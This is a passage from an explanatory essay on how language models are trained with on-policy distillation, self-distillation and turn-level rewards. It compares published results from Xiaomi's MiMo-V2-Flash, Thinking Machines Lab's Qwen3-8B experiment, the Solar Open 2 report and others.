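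Patel points out that once the student makes a mistake, the rest of its attempt follows a path the teacher would never have taken, so the teacher's later scores are of little use. A possible remedy is to have the teacher rewrite the attempt from the mistake onwards. A harder problem is that the model may draw the wrong lesson. If the company actually rejected Monday's claim because a receipt was missing, self-distillation would train the agent to ask for approvals it doesn't need. In Patel's scenario, a person approves a week's work before the model learns from it, so the choice of which experience to keep still depends on a judgement of the outcome.

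Distillation from an earlier version of a model can restore skills that later training damaged. When Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, its score on questions about them rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original model as the teacher then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the score on company questions to 41%.

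The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi that served as its own teacher in some fields and learned from other teachers in the rest. Its scores changed by less than a point on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 50.0 to 54.1 on hard general prompts, and fell from 90.1 to 86.2 on creative writing. In both studies the model learned from an earlier version of itself that had no additional experience, so neither study tests whether self-distillation can turn a week's work into lasting skill, as Patel hopes it can.

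### Which released models use dense signals

Developers now use on-policy distillation mainly to combine skills. Training a model for one task can make it worse at another. For example, *UI-MOPD* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning on mathematics may shorten a model's reasoning and impair its open-ended writing. Xiaomi avoided this by training a separate specialist model for each field. After a shared stage of imitation, the specialists were trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards from programs, unit tests and model judges using rubrics. The final model then attempted tasks from every field, and the specialist in each task's field scored the tokens it produced. By default, Xiaomi adds an outcome advantage to the specialist's score.

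| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student nearly matched or slightly exceeded its teacher on every test in the table except BrowseComp, where it closed only a third of the gap. The BrowseComp teacher was also the only one of the five trained by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. Long searches may be harder to teach token by token, but with a single result we can't separate that from the effect of a different kind of teacher.

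Other developers have adopted similar recipes. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists into one model with 250 billion parameters, using only the teachers' scores as the training signal. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3 and GLM-5 among the models whose training includes the method. Lambert adds DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models. The Solar report also cites similar recipes from DeepSeek and Nvidia, which makes Nemotron, but Lambert's slides are the only evidence here for the GPT models.

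There is much less evidence of turn-level rewards in released models. Kimi-Researcher, Deep Research and Xiaomi's coding specialist all learned from final results. Xiaomi's model trained in about 120,000 environments, where unit tests checked its work. The controlled experiments that found gains from turn rewards used research models with 30 billion parameters or fewer. Companies may use turn rewards without disclosing it, but nothing in these accounts suggests that the practice has become standard.

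### A return of process signals

Signals finer than one score per attempt have returned in work that is hard to check, as the easy-checking explanation predicts, but also in work that is easy to check. Released models use on-policy distillation in mathematics and programming because it takes little compute and preserves several skills at once. TRACE's turn rewards helped with search questions whose answers a program could check instantly. The difficulty there was working out which of many turns had led to the answer. Checking an answer and assigning credit for it are separate problems, so one can be easy when the other is hard. The emotional-support experiment fits the original prediction better, but it covers only one kind of conversation, with simulated users.

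The new signals fit the bitter-lesson reading because models compute them, and in Xiaomi's case most of the specialist teachers had themselves learned from outcome rewards. *AgentProcessBench* still uses human step labels, but its 8,509 labels are about 1% of the number in PRM800K, and they are mainly for testing judges. Fan and colleagues also used 800 of the labelled attempts to train a judge with reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy on steps in the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%. They didn't train an agent with that judge, so it is unknown whether human labels would make better turn rewards than TRACE's computed ones.

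On-policy distillation fits Sutton's lesson poorly in one respect, because a student that learns only to match its teacher stops improving once it does, however much computation the developer adds. To address this, Xiaomi proposes a cycle in which the combined model goes back to reinforcement learning, produces stronger specialists and then learns from them. The token-level scores reduce the computation each round needs, but the specialists' new abilities still have to come mostly from outcome rewards.
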